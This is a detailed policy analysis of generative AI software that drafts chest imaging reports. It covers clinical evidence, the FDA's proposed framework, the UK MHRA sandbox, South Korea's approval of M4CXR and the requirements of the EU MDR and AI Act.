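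They also tested whether the drafts flagged unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed prompt attention. Among 97,651 radiographs, the system found 24 of 33 such cases, a sensitivity of 73% (95% confidence interval 56% to 85%). Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain, while the drafts reported no significant pneumothorax. The small pneumothorax in the emergency case is the kind this system was most likely to miss.

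The study was not randomised. Radiologists decided when to use a draft, and the reviewers never compared a drafted report with an independently dictated one for the same image.

### How much time do drafts save?

Several other teams have measured reporting time, with very different results. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, had two junior radiologists report on each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, one with an AI draft and one without. A senior radiologist then finalised the report.

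Hong and co-authors had five radiologists read 758 stored chest radiographs, first without AI drafts and then with them. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* and *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* cover the study. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Singapore in which eight radiologists reported 1,054 radiographs in the usual way and again with AI at least four weeks later. The system turned the output of detection software into a template, which the radiologists edited. It was not a vision-language model. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) covers CT scans, which take much longer to report than radiographs.

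| Study | Time without AI text | Time with AI text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, live use | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 15.5% |
| Bai and colleagues, live use | 148 seconds | 121 seconds | 18% |
| Hong and co-authors, in Health Imaging, stored images | 34 seconds | 20 seconds | 42% |
| Sridharan and colleagues, second reading of the same images | 2 minutes | 32 seconds | 73% |
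| *NV-Reason-CT*, CT | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | 50% |

The two studies in live care found the smallest savings. Radiologists may work faster on an image when their report will not affect a patient, and the Singapore team also used different systems to record the times in its two sessions. Dreyer's estimate of a 150% gain in efficiency would require a radiologist to spend 60% less time on each examination, a far larger saving than either live study found.

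Faster reporting is a benefit only if the reports remain as good. Bai and colleagues found higher quality scores with drafts (4.36 compared with 4.12). *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that sensitivity rose for several findings in the study by Hong and co-authors, including from 84% to 91% for a widened outline of the centre of the chest. The Singapore study did not measure accuracy, and *NV-Reason-CT* acknowledges that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

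In Singapore, the radiologists removed at least one of the software's suggestions in 47% of cases but added a finding in only 3%. The low rate of additions may mean that the software missed little, or that the radiologists did not search for what it had missed. Only a CT scan or an independent panel could show which explanation is right.

The same doubt applies to a second study by Hong and co-authors, in which drafts cut reading time by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). The five radiologists accepted more drafts without changes as the study went on. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* notes that the researchers suggested growing confidence as the reason, but growing inattention would have the same effect. Experiments that deliberately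 give radiologists misleading AI advice can better distinguish between the two.

### Who produced the figures?

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from people connected with the model being tested. Northwestern tested its own model, Bai and colleagues tested theirs, and Hong's first study disclosed that its corresponding author worked for the developer. But these researchers published their methods, so others can judge the results.

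Company announcements provide less evidence. Mosaic Clinical Technologies says that Cognita CXR improved radiologists' detection of certain findings by 16% to 65% and their efficiency by 18%. In its press release on Business Wire, the company calls the data preliminary and internal. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) gives the same figures without a study design or sample size. The detection figures are hard to interpret without the starting detection rates. If a 65% improvement is relative, it could mean that radiologists went from finding 40 of 100 cases to 66, or from 4 to fewer than 7. A buyer would also need to know how many false findings came with the gain. The efficiency figure is more plausible because it is close to the results from live care.

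Aidoc has run a larger study of First Read, with more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent specialists reviewed the reports without knowing which ones had involved the software. This blinding protects against biased grading but not against biased selection, which would occur if radiologists used First Read mainly for easy cases.

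### What an adequate validation would contain

None of these studies alone would support the sale of a broad drafter. The FDA has proposed a competency assessment for generative products, but the evidence above already suggests what manufacturers should have to measure.

A company should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each finding that could seriously harm a patient if missed. Blankemeier is right that nobody can do this for every possible finding. Pneumoperitoneum, free air in the abdomen that often means a perforated bowel, appeared in one of the 478 patients in Seoul. At that rate, a company would need about 96,000 consecutive patients to collect 200 cases. But it can collect positive cases of perhaps 20 dangerous findings from hospital archives. For everything else, it can have radiologists grade a random sample of whole drafts.

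The graded sample should give separate rates for serious omissions and fabricated findings, because a combined score can hide either. The sample also has to be large. If graders find no serious omission in 300 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The Singapore hospital reports about 145,000 chest radiographs a year, so a 1% rate would mean about 1,450 drafts with a serious omission.

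Running the drafter repeatedly on the same images would show whether it is consistent. Suppose one product always finds the same 80 of 100 nodules, while another has an 80% chance of finding each nodule on any run. Both have a sensitivity of about 80% in a single test, but two runs of the second product on the same scan would give different results for a given nodule 32% of the time. The manufacturer should test the product at the settings hospitals will use and repeat the test when it updates the model.

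Finally, the manufacturer has to test the radiologist and the draft together. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 nodules, and the drafting software finds 70. If she keeps those 70 and finds 20 of the 30 that the draft omits, her reports will contain 90. If the draft makes her search less carefully and she finds only 5 of the 30, her reports will contain 75, fewer than she finds alone. The software's sensitivity is 70% in both cases, so the manufacturer must compare the signed reports with CT or another independent standard to learn which has happened.

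## What rules are regulators designing for generative AI?

A company that wants to sell AI report-drafting software in the US can work out which legal route to take, but not how much evidence the FDA will require. Regulators in three countries are working out how much evidence is enough. The FDA has asked for comments on a possible framework, the UK regulator has run experiments with manufacturers, and South Korea has approved software that drafts chest radiograph reports.

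### From an advisory meeting to a discussion paper

The US work goes back to November 2024, when the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting, which covered generative devices over two days. The FDA's transcript shows that Dreyer spoke about narrow and generative AI in a risk management session on the first day. On the second day, the FDA heard an industry view on evaluation methods and performance after sale. These topics make up most of the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. According to Innolitics, the paper has 30 pages and 26 questions and cites the 2024 meeting as its origin.

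The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not propose a change of policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal authority to adopt the paper's ideas. Those ideas apply only to software that is already a medical device, so the decision-support criteria still determine whether an impression generator is a medical device.

Formal rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, such as authorising the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had provided for them. It could also make policy on AI report drafters this way before it issues formal rules.

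### The two risk axes

The FDA's possible framework grades each software function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions:

1. Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
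3. Action under the supervision of a health care professional.
4. Fully autonomous action.

Actions include prescribing a drug, starting a set of clinical orders and, importantly for radiology, assigning a diagnosis.

The second axis is the potential harm from relying on a wrong output, ranging from limited to severe. Autonomous software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would therefore rank below autonomous software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Information can also be high-risk. In FDA examples cited by Innolitics, advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high.

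The FDA would look at the substance of an output instead of its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), text can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether software is riskier when its users are patients, or generalists instead of specialists, because they may be less able to judge the output. The same draft chest report could then be rated riskier if it went to an emergency doctor than if it went to a radiologist. The FDA is also considering rating measurement functions as riskier, since users often cannot check the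 measurements independently.

### Where reporting software might fall

The FDA paper's published examples do not include radiology reports, so the placements in this table are inferences from its criteria.

| Software | Independence | Harm if wrong | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression generator | Non-directive if it only restates findings; action-directing if it recommends a CT scan | Severe if it drops an urgent finding | Whether naming a disease the radiologist did not dictate counts as assigning a diagnosis |
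| Report drafter | Action under supervision, or action-directing information | Severe for a missed pneumothorax, limited for a slightly misjudged heart size | Whether a draft is an action before anyone signs it |
| Autonomous reporter | Fully autonomous | Depends on the examination; severe if it passes a cancer as normal | How far a restriction to normal examinations lowers the risk |

The drafter is the hardest to place. The text "small left apical pneumothorax" is a diagnosis, and the radiologist's signature looks much like the supervision in the third position. The manufacturer could argue instead that the draft is only information, since nothing happens to the patient until she signs, but the first reading seems closer to the FDA's examples. It is also unclear how to grade harm for a product that covers a hundred findings. Grading by the worst one would put nearly every chest drafter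 at the severe end, which is probably right but would make the axis useless for telling them apart.

The first axis also measures how much supervision a product has, but not whether that supervision works. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axis to the probability of harm, because errors are more likely to reach patients as oversight decreases. Suppose a drafter omits a dangerous finding from 2% of its drafts. If radiologists catch nine in ten of these omissions, 0.2% of signed reports will contain one, but if they catch only half, 1% will. An autonomous product that handled only easy examinations and missed something dangerous in 0.5% of them would do less harm than the drafter whose omissions are caught half the time, although it is further along the axis.

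The FDA questioned this kind of supervision in April, when it refused Harrison.ai's petition and said that radiologists often cannot tell a correct mark from a false alarm when they read the image. How regulators treat a tool that drafts reports under supervision should therefore depend on evidence about the radiologists who use it, not only on instructions that require review.

Covington points out that the framework also leaves open whether a given function is a device, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and how the grid relates to device Classes I, II and III. A manufacturer could agree with the FDA on where its drafting tool belongs on the grid and still not know which study to run.

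### Testing software like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering what it calls competency-based assessment for generative AI devices, because their possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous to test, according to MedTech Dive. The approach is similar to how a medical school examines a student on a sample of cases and then watches her work, since it can't test her on every patient she might meet. The assessment would cover the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and screen layout, rather than the foundation model alone.

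The first stage is benchmarking, which uses reusable tests and datasets without involving patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, which fall into four groups. The last column shows how a manufacturer might apply each group to a tool that drafts chest imaging reports.

| Group | What the FDA might test | Possible question for a chest drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty | Does it describe a faint pneumothorax as possible, or leave it out? |
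| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge, analysing information, measurement, communication | Does it measure the 9 mm nodule correctly? |
| Generalisability | Consistency over repeated runs, performance in subgroups | Does it report the nodule every time, and equally well in women and men? |
| Agentic conduct, if relevant | Carrying out multi-step tasks safely | Does it wait for approval before ordering a CT scan? |

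This list suits a chatbot better than software that drafts imaging reports. It includes follow-up questions, empathy and resistance to emotional manipulation, but nothing specifically about finding abnormalities on an image. The closest item is "clinical knowledge and task fidelity". Drafting software could do well on most of the list and still miss small nodules, so its manufacturer would need to test its sensitivity for each type of finding, as is already done for detection software.

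Manufacturers would set the scoring rules and pass marks before testing. Graders, including any language models used as graders, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. Public test sets are also a problem because a foundation model may have trained on them. The FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep test data secret and run parts of the assessment, according to the law firm WSGR.

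The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs.
2. Shadow deployment.
3. Standardised interactions with actors playing patients.
4. Clinicians' assessment of real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Shadow deployment means running the software in a working hospital without letting its output affect care. The software would analyse the chest-pain patient's radiograph as soon as it arrived and store the draft where the radiologist could not see it, while she dictated her report as usual. Researchers would later compare the draft with her report, and with a CT scan if he had one.

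Shadow deployment has clear advantages over a collection of stored images because it tests the drafter on every patient in order of arrival, including those with poor images, and with disease as common as in practice. But the radiologist never sees the draft, so shadow deployment cannot show whether a draft would have made her search the right lung less carefully. The FDA recognises the issue, and WSGR reports that the agency may treat the human and the AI as a team when deciding what to measure.

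Whether a drafter passes could also depend on what it is compared with. For free text, the FDA suggests an objective clinical reference, a panel of clinicians, or clinicians of ordinary ability. In the Seoul study, the commercial drafter had fewer serious misses than the radiologists but more false nodules. It might pass if its missed findings were compared with an ordinary radiologist's, but fail if its false findings were checked against CT and had to stay below a limit. The FDA also asks whether performance should sometimes be compared with what would happen without the device, such as a long wait for a specialist. A drafter that is clearly worse than a radiologist might still help a hospital that has no radiologist at night, although nobody there could check its drafts properly.

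Lenz, a device regulation specialist, thinks the two stages are essentially verification and validation under new names. Her stronger criticism is that the FDA does not explain how a manufacturer should set its pass marks. This is a serious gap for report drafters. A test can show that a product omits 3% of pneumothoraces, but the framework does not explain how to decide whether 3% is acceptable.

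### Can one language model grade another?

Radiologists' time is expensive, so manufacturers would like software to do most of the grading. Innolitics, which sells them regulatory services, has promoted the idea since 2024. It suggests that people label perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 reports, which are then used to train a language model to grade the rest. Its method requires engineers and radiologists to audit the grader, with acceptance rates above 95%.

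The UK has tried something similar with radiology impressions. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies test products with the regulator's help and without affecting patients. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers four products that completed the first round between 2024 and March 2025. One was AutoImpression, an impression generator still in development that Philips had added to its radiology image storage system (MHRA, *AI Airlock pilot cohort*).

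Philips wanted a wider range of test reports than its real data offered, so the project used a language model to write 4,000 synthetic ones. These kept the structure of real reports from a US hospital database but had different medical content. A language model then wrote impressions, and another scored each one from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Two radiologists independently reviewed 70 pairs of reports and impressions and said whether they agreed with the scores.

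| Quality | What it means | Radiologists' decisions agreeing with the judge, of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The impression is well organised and concise | 117 (84%) |
| Groundedness | It contains only what the findings support | 109 (78%) |
| Accuracy | Its facts are correct | 105 (75%) |
| Completeness | It leaves out nothing relevant | 91 (65%) |

Agreement between the judge and the radiologists was lowest on completeness, which covers omissions. The radiologists counted omissions under completeness, but the judge tended to treat them as failures of groundedness. The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones. For example, the radiologists objected to advice on surgery, which a radiologist would not normally give. A developer who tuned an impression generator to score well with this judge might therefore produce software that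 gives more advice than it should. In the US, that could also affect whether the FDA enforces device requirements against the software.

Philips also inserted errors into 40 reports, such as swapping left and right or reversing a negation, to test whether the judge would detect them. The case study's results do not include a detection rate, which would have been the most useful number for a regulator.

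The MHRA's main worry was circularity, meaning that a language model grading another model's text may share that model's errors and reinforce them. The FDA's condition that a grader be independent of the manufacturer and the model developer would help, but models from legally separate companies can still make the same errors if their training data is similar.

In a separate exercise, two radiologists compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals, and their scores generally showed no significant correlation with each other. The MHRA thought the sample may have been too small, or the radiologists may have had too little training in the scoring. It also said the work did not imply a deficiency in Philips's product or set new requirements for it. The experiment is best read as a test of the testing method, and on this evidence a language model is not ready to be the only check for omissions.

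SmartGuideline, another product in the pilot, illustrates the risk of reducing one type of error at the expense of another. It answers doctors' questions from official UK guidelines, looking up the relevant passages before writing. An early version produced no hallucinations in 413 answers, compared with six in 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but it failed to answer 35 questions. A later version reduced these failures to five in 436. Report-drafting software that became more cautious in this way would be harder to supervise, because a radiologist cannot see that a fluent draft has left out a nodule as easily as a doctor can see that a question has gone unanswered.

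MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) announced the results of the sandbox's second phase, which included seven technologies, one of them clinical note-taking software. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* covers work up to March 2026, and its findings and recommendations are not binding. In July, the regulator also published evidence on its current framework after a consultation that drew about 760 responses, according to the UK Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026).

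### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

In what may be the most contested idea in its paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift (a gradual change in performance as patients, equipment or the software change).

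Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues through every update and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm has a commercial interest, but its point about versions is a good one for AI tools that draft reports, which may depend on a foundation model that another company updates.

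Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through. Existing guidance allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in De Novo and premarket approval decisions, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to use that option. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority.

Sampling is also slow to detect rare errors. The Singapore hospital in the previous section reports about 12,000 chest radiographs a month. If a drafter used on all of them omitted a serious finding in 1% of drafts, clinicians who reviewed 300 drafts a month would expect to find three such errors. If an update doubled the rate to 2%, they would expect six. An alarm triggered by six or more errors would miss the doubling in about 45% of months, and would go off in about 8% of months when nothing had changed. By the end of the first month after the update, about 240 drafts would have contained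 a serious omission, up from 120 a month before, though radiologists would have caught some of them.

Before selling an AI drafter, a company can test how often it misses the most dangerous findings by using a few hundred positive cases from hospital archives. Monitoring after sale is a poor substitute for this test, though it is a reasonable substitute for guessing how performance will change over time. The FDA could therefore accept uncertainty about future changes in performance without accepting it about the rate of missed findings.

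A predetermined change control plan might cover some of a manufacturer's changes to a generative system, but Hall Render notes that these systems can evolve in ways that are hard to specify in advance.

### Master files for foundation models

A company that builds a drafter on another firm's foundation model may know little about how that firm trained it. The FDA suggests using its existing device master files, which hold a supplier's confidential information. The developer of the model would send a file directly to the FDA and could let the drafter company cite it in its own submission. FDA reviewers could then read the file without showing it to the company.

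A file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different patient groups and the developer's commitments to announce updates. If the file showed that the model had been trained on the public chest radiographs that the drafter company used as its test set, reviewers would know to discount the test results.

Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA accepts that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A general AI company that earns little from medical devices may not file. Even a complete file would not authorise the model for medical use, and the company making the report-drafting tool would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The files would be of little use to hospitals because their contents would stay confidential.

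### Responses, and who answers for an error

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 submissions with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency appears to have issued no draft guidance on generative devices by early December.

One of the hardest questions is who should be responsible when generative software makes an error. In its paper, the FDA keeps the manufacturer responsible for showing that the finished device is safe and effective. But it also asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies, and sharing that work could let each group blame the others.

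The case for holding developers responsible is that they choose the training data, control updates and can run the drafting software thousands of times. A radiologist sees one draft at a time and cannot know that an omission is part of a pattern. If signing the report made her solely responsible, the developer would also have less reason to reduce omissions.

The argument for relying on clinicians to check draft reports is that only they can see the patient's image, history and draft together. A manufacturer cannot stop a radiologist from signing a draft without looking, or a hospital from using the software on kinds of patients it was never tested on. In its advice to the FDA on drafting software, the American College of Radiology relies on this check by clinicians.

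UK law already places duties on both manufacturers and health care providers. The MHRA's pilot report notes that a hallucination might count as a failure of the manufacturer's performance claims, and once it enters a medical record, the rules on providers' records also apply. The MHRA saw a need to clarify how these duties fit together.

A sensible rule for AI-drafted reports would make each party responsible for the errors it can detect. A radiologist can check a sentence about fluid at the base of the left lung, so she should be responsible if she signs it without looking. The manufacturer should be responsible if the software omits findings more often than it claimed, because only data from many patients will reveal this. The rule would not settle every case, but it is more useful than saying that a human remains in charge.

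### South Korea has approved a report drafter

South Korea has reached decisions faster than the US or the UK. Its Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025, and the government issued a guideline on generative AI devices the same day, as MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2025) reported. In the presentation *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea*, Kwon (2025), an official of the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, says the guideline uses case studies to explain which products count as generative devices, and covers risk management and performance evaluation. Kwon also lists a change in the evidence the ministry accepts, from only clinical trials on patients to a broader range of health data.

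Report drafters were among the first products to use the new system. In April 2025, Soombit.ai received South Korea's first approval for a clinical trial of generative software that drafts X-ray readings (Yoo, 2025, *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea*). Soombit.ai makes AIRead, the commercial drafter in the Seoul study. In November 2026, it announced 15 billion won in funding to expand into CT and MRI (백, 2026, *숨빗AI, 시리즈A·스케일업 팁스로 150억원 확보…"CT·MRI 판독 AI 확장*).

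A competitor, Deepnoid, reached the market with M4CXR. The ministry approved its trial plan in August 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepnoid Receives MFDS Approval for Clinical Trial Plan of Generative AI 'M4CXR'*, and the company announced full approval on 26 June 2026. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reports that M4CXR drafts text on 41 types of normal and abnormal findings on chest radiographs. M4CXR is a Class 3 device, the second-highest of Korea's four risk classes.

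Deepnoid supported the application with a retrospective trial at several hospitals. The trial compared the rate of incorrect diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports. Like the MASAI trial, it tested for non-inferiority, meaning the software could be no more than a set margin worse. M4CXR passed overall, in every hospital and age group, and among outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people having health screening. The announcement does not give the error rates or the margin, so readers cannot tell how demanding the test was.

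The fixed list of findings probably made approval practical, because it gives the regulator something definite to test even though the product writes free text. But a draft that reads like a full report could omit an abnormality that isn't on the list. The trial also compared drafts with radiologists' reports and did not test how radiologists perform with and without drafts. In the FDA's terms, it was a retrospective evaluation, the least demanding of the five forms of clinical confirmation.

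Korean hospitals have started to buy M4CXR. In September 2026, Deepnoid announced a contract with the 1,050-bed Jeonbuk National University Hospital (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Supplies AI X-Ray Report Generation Solution*). The company says M4CXR was trained on over 10 million images and reports and produces a draft in 2.3 seconds on average (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. to Generate Revenue in the Second Half of the Year*).

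The ministry has continued to add detail to its system. In August it set out how it will certify manufacturers' management of AI devices, including their safety controls, according to 조 (2026) in *식약처, AI 디지털의료기기 우수 관리체계 인증 가이드라인 마련*. It followed this on 30 September with a guideline on reviewing software for professional users, according to 신 (2026) in *식약처, '전문가용 디지털의료기소프트웨어' 허가·심사 기준 마련*.

Korean chest radiologists were cautious about AI-drafted reports. For *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, a 2025 position statement from the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, 20 specialists tried two earlier drafting tools, AIRead and KARA-CXR, on 60 radiographs from their own hospitals and considered six clinical settings. According to *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, a summary by the blogger jryoungw, they reached a positive consensus on only two points, both limited to health screening: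 the drafts were reliable, and hospitals with radiologists could use them if a radiologist validated every report.

Other evidence on KARA-CXR was more favourable. Seven chest radiologists found more than 85% of its reports acceptable, similar to the figure for radiologist-written reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. The position statement did not cover M4CXR, so it doesn't contradict the M4CXR trial. But that trial included emergency patients like the man with chest pain, and the specialists had not agreed that drafts were appropriate in emergency rooms, even with a radiologist checking them.

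## What does EU law require?

EU law has no special rules for software that drafts imaging reports. The manufacturer has to comply with two general laws: the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which already applies, and the AI Act, whose main requirements will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Neither law requires a similar product to be on the market already, so the software avoids the predicate problem it faces in the US. The harder questions in the EU are which risk class the software belongs to and how much evidence the manufacturer must provide for that class.

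### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Rule 11 covers software. According to the wording given by Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

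Read literally, the rule would put a lot of emergency imaging software in class III, because a wrong decision about an emergency patient can be fatal. MDCG's software guidance makes the rule less strict by basing the class partly on how much the output contributes to the decision.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
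|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The columns come from the international framework that the FDA used in its 2019 draft guidance. Software "drives" management if, for example, it helps a clinician reach a diagnosis, and "informs" management if it only compiles information or lists options.

An impression generator mostly compiles what the radiologist has dictated, which suggests class IIa. But if its manufacturer intends it for emergency patients and it recommends a specific next step, such as a CT scan, it arguably drives clinical management in a critical situation and belongs in class IIb.

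Software that drafts reports on emergency chest radiographs is probably in class IIb, because it helps the radiologist diagnose conditions that can kill, such as a large pneumothorax. It could arguably be in class III, because the draft states the diagnosis in full and MDCG's examples of class III include software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment. The manufacturer's best argument against class III is that the radiologist reads the image herself and makes the diagnosis. But Rule 11 does not mention human review, and a notified body may doubt that radiologists will check every draft properly.

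If a device's intended purpose fits more than one part of the rule, the strictest part applies. The class of report-drafting software therefore depends on the most dangerous condition it covers, even if many of the findings in a typical report are harmless.

### What the notified body checks

For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares for itself that the product complies. From class IIa upwards it needs a certificate from a notified body, which it chooses and pays. The usual assessment works like this:

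1. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products.
2. It reviews the technical documentation, which includes the intended purpose, the risk analysis, the software tests and the clinical evaluation.
3. If both are satisfactory, it issues a certificate for up to five years, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.
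4. It audits the manufacturer at least once a year and reviews substantial changes.

The notified body examines the documentation of every class III device. For class IIa and IIb devices, it may examine the documentation of representative devices only, so a company with several similar products might be able to add another without a full review of the new product's documentation. The FDA refused to give manufacturers similar trust when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition.

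Hospitals see little of this evidence. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, so a hospital buying a class IIb drafter would depend on what the company chose to disclose. The quality of assessments has also varied. *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026), from the industry's European trade association, MedTech Europe, welcomed a new Commission regulation, 2026/977, that aims to make assessments more predictable and consistent.

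### Clinical evaluation in three steps

The clinical evaluation is the manufacturer's case that its device works for patients. A 2020 MDCG document divides it into three steps for software.

The first is valid clinical association, meaning that the output corresponds to a real clinical condition. For a pneumothorax, textbooks and guidelines are enough to show this. If a drafter also reported a new AI-derived heart failure risk score, the manufacturer would have to show that the score is associated with heart failure.

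To establish technical performance, the manufacturer then shows that the software accurately and reliably produces its intended output from the input. If the software drafts imaging reports, its drafts should match a reference standard on the presence, side and size of each finding, across different scanners and repeated runs.

The last step is to show clinical performance, meaning that the output is clinically relevant when the intended users apply it to the intended patients. Evidence can include sensitivity and specificity in emergency patients, or a reader study.

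A pneumothorax detector has a single claim to test in these three steps, while a report drafter makes different claims in every report. The steps don't explain how to score free text or how many findings to test individually. The manufacturer has to decide what level of clinical evidence is enough and justify it to the notified body. This gives the manufacturer of a drafter more freedom than the FDA's special controls would, but two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about similar evidence.

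The MDR normally requires a clinical investigation (a study on human participants) for class III devices, with some exceptions. A class IIb drafter might reach the market with evidence only from stored images and a reader study. The disagreement over whether a drafter "diagnoses" or "drives" could therefore determine whether anyone tests it on new patients before sale.

### How a device becomes a high-risk AI system

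The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it calls high-risk. An AI system in a medical device is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a device itself or a safety component of one, and the MDR must require a third party, known as a notified body, to assess that device. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that most AI devices need this assessment and are therefore high-risk.

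An impression generator in class IIa and a drafter in class III would face the same list of AI Act requirements. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that being high-risk under the AI Act does not change a product's device class.

The MDR lets hospitals make devices, including software, for their own use without assessment by a notified body if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A European hospital that trained its own report-drafting software, as Northwestern did, would therefore apparently fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its patients would be exposed to the same kinds of error.

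The table gives the main requirements and what each might mean for a drafter.

| Subject | What the AI Act requires | Possible application to a chest drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process that covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Plan for radiologists who sign drafts without searching the image |
| Data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, examined for bias | Include patients lying down, and images from small hospitals |
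| Documentation | An up-to-date technical file | Describe how the company trained and tested the model |
| Logging | Automatic records of events during use | Record which software version wrote each draft |
| Transparency | Instructions that state accuracy, limitations and, where appropriate, results for specific groups | State how often drafts omit small nodules |
| Accuracy | An appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, and resistance to errors and attacks | Check that repeated runs report the same findings |

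The Act also requires systems to be designed to allow effective human oversight. It sets no minimum accuracy for any product and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards.

Much of this overlaps with the MDR, which already requires risk management, technical documentation and software that performs reliably. The rules on data and logging add the most, because the MDR does not specifically regulate training data or require automatic records. For software that drafts reports, the most useful record would be the original draft, since a hospital could compare it with the signed report and count the corrections. The Act requires a log of events but does not expressly require anyone to keep the draft.

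The main guidance on applying both laws is document 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from MDCG (2025) and the AI Board, a committee of the member states. It lets manufacturers use one quality management system and one technical file for both laws if these fully cover each law's requirements. In *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603300154*, German health technology associations complain that the document mostly repeats the legal texts without interpreting them. They particularly wanted answers about software changes and clinical investigations. The lack of guidance on software changes is important for drafters because their underlying models change often.

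### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Under the amended Article 113, the new date applies to systems that count as high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I, the category that covers medical devices. The only exception is Article 6(5), which concerns Commission guidelines. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

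Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to those in Section B. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so they remain subject to the high-risk rules.

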